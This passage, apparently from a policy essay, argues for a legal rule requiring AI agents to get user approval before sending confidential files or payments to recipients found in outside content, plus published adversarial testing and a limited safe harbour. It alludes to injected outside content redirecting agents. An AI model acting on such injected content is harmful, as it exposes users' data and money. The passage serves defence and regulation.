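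Waiting for a perfect control also has a drawback, because vendors are already selling agents and a general duty of reasonable care gives them little idea of what to build. Legislators could reasonably name a few controls that rely on ordinary software and leave the rest to testing. For example, they could require an agent to get the user's approval before it sends a confidential file or a payment to a recipient who first appeared in outside content, and to show the user where it found that recipient. Vendors could meet this rule with CaMeL, FIDES or a simple list of approved addresses, so it wouldn't commit the industry to one design. The rule is also specific enough for engineers to test and courts to enforce.

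Detectors and training are poor grounds for legal immunity. The law could instead require vendors to publish up-to-date results of testing them against attackers who adapt to the defence. Publishing these results would give a vendor good evidence of care, but the vendor would still be responsible for leaving out an easily added limit on what the system can do.

Any safe harbour should be partial and temporary. Congress could follow Texas and protect businesses only from punitive damages, so that they remain liable for ordinary losses and have a reason to prevent them. It could also end the protection after three years unless NIST finds that the named controls still work, and withhold it from a vendor that knew of an open route for attack and didn't close it. The approval rule would need this review as much as any other, because its value depends on people reading the approval prompts, and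 an agency could measure whether they do.
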